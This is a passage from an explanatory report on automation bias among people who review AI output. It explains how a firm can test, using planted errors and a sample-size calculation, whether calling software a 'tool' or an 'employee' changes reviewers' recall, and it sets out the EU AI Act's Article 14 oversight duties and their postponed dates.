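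That estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. A firm that planted typing mistakes would overestimate how well its reviewers perform, because people catch these far more often than errors that take specialist knowledge to spot. It would do better to reuse real errors from its own past. Reviewers may resent what looks like a trap, and a firm that punishes people for missing planted errors will probably teach them to look for those instead of real ones. The firm should tell staff about the practice in advance and use the results to improve the process.

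### How an organisation can test its own label

A firm that already uses seeded errors can test whether its label affects its own staff by randomly giving reviewers one of two introductions to the same system and having them all check the same documents. The introductions should differ only in the noun, unlike those for ALEX-3 and the AI tool.

The number of planted errors needed in each group depends on the recall the firm expects under each label, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on their average, *p̄*:

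*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 713 errors per group for a fall from 0.37 to 0.30, which is roughly what Wiles and colleagues found where AI was on the chart.

This calculation treats every planted error as independent, but some reviewers are more careful than others, so results from the same reviewer are correlated. To correct for this, the firm has to multiply the result by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of planted errors each reviewer sees and *ρ* is that correlation. With 10 errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 1,355 planted errors, or 136 reviewers.

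| Planted errors per reviewer | Reviewers needed per group (*ρ* = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 136 |
| 20 | 104 |
| 40 | 88 |

Each additional planted error helps less. Even with unlimited errors, each group would need at least 72 reviewers to average out differences between people. If the correlation were 0.2, a test with 10 errors per reviewer would need 200 reviewers per group instead of 136, so estimating the correlation in a small pilot is worthwhile.

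Many firms don't have 272 people who review the same kind of document. With 40 reviewers in each group and 10 errors each, a firm could reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 0.37 to about 0.24. It could instead have everyone review one batch under each label, in random order, and compare each person's two results. About 65 reviewers in total would then be enough under the same assumptions. But someone who hears the same software called a tool on Monday and an employee on Thursday will probably guess what the firm is testing.

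The firm should choose its main measure before it looks at the results, and should also record false alarms, since a label might make people flag more of everything. If it finds no difference, it shouldn't conclude that the label has no effect, because even with 136 reviewers per group, a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a real fall of about 0.05.

### What the EU AI Act requires

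The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists other things overseers must be able to do, including understanding the system's limitations, overriding its output and stopping it safely. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

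Companies don't have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems yet, because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on 24 July 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Software that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but an agent that drafts internal budgets probably would not. The Commission's page shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

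Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the awareness duty expressly applies only to the provider, although the organisation using the system controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. Their argument also fits role labels, because a software company may sell a product as an "AI Teammate", but the employer decides whether to introduce it as a colleague and put it on the organisation chart. Article 26 requires employers and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this requirement could plausibly be read to include a duty to address automation bias.

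Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to issue a notice. The third Deusto experiment suggests that a notice might achieve little. They argue that the test should be whether a measure works, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

Proving that it doesn't work would be difficult. A single missed error doesn't show that a reviewer was biased, so a court would need many decisions and the right answer to each. Records from seeded errors could provide these for wrong dates and totals, but not for questions of judgement. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from other researchers, a hiring system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's 80% fairness threshold. A reviewer might still conclude that the selection was fair, and there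 is no agreed answer to check that conclusion against.

A provider could also try to protect itself by making overseers too suspicious. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the harm would fall on the organisation using the system and on the people it makes decisions about, such as an applicant whom the AI correctly recommends but a reviewer wrongly rejects. This is another reason to measure false alarms as well as missed errors.

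For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires that at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. "Separately" comes close to requiring a blinded second review, but the article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

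Article 14 doesn't govern whether a company calls its system a tool or an employee. More detail could come from harmonised standards, technical documents that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for these in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, which could in time include research on labels. For now, a significant result in one subgroup of managers would be a weak basis for regulating what companies call their software.
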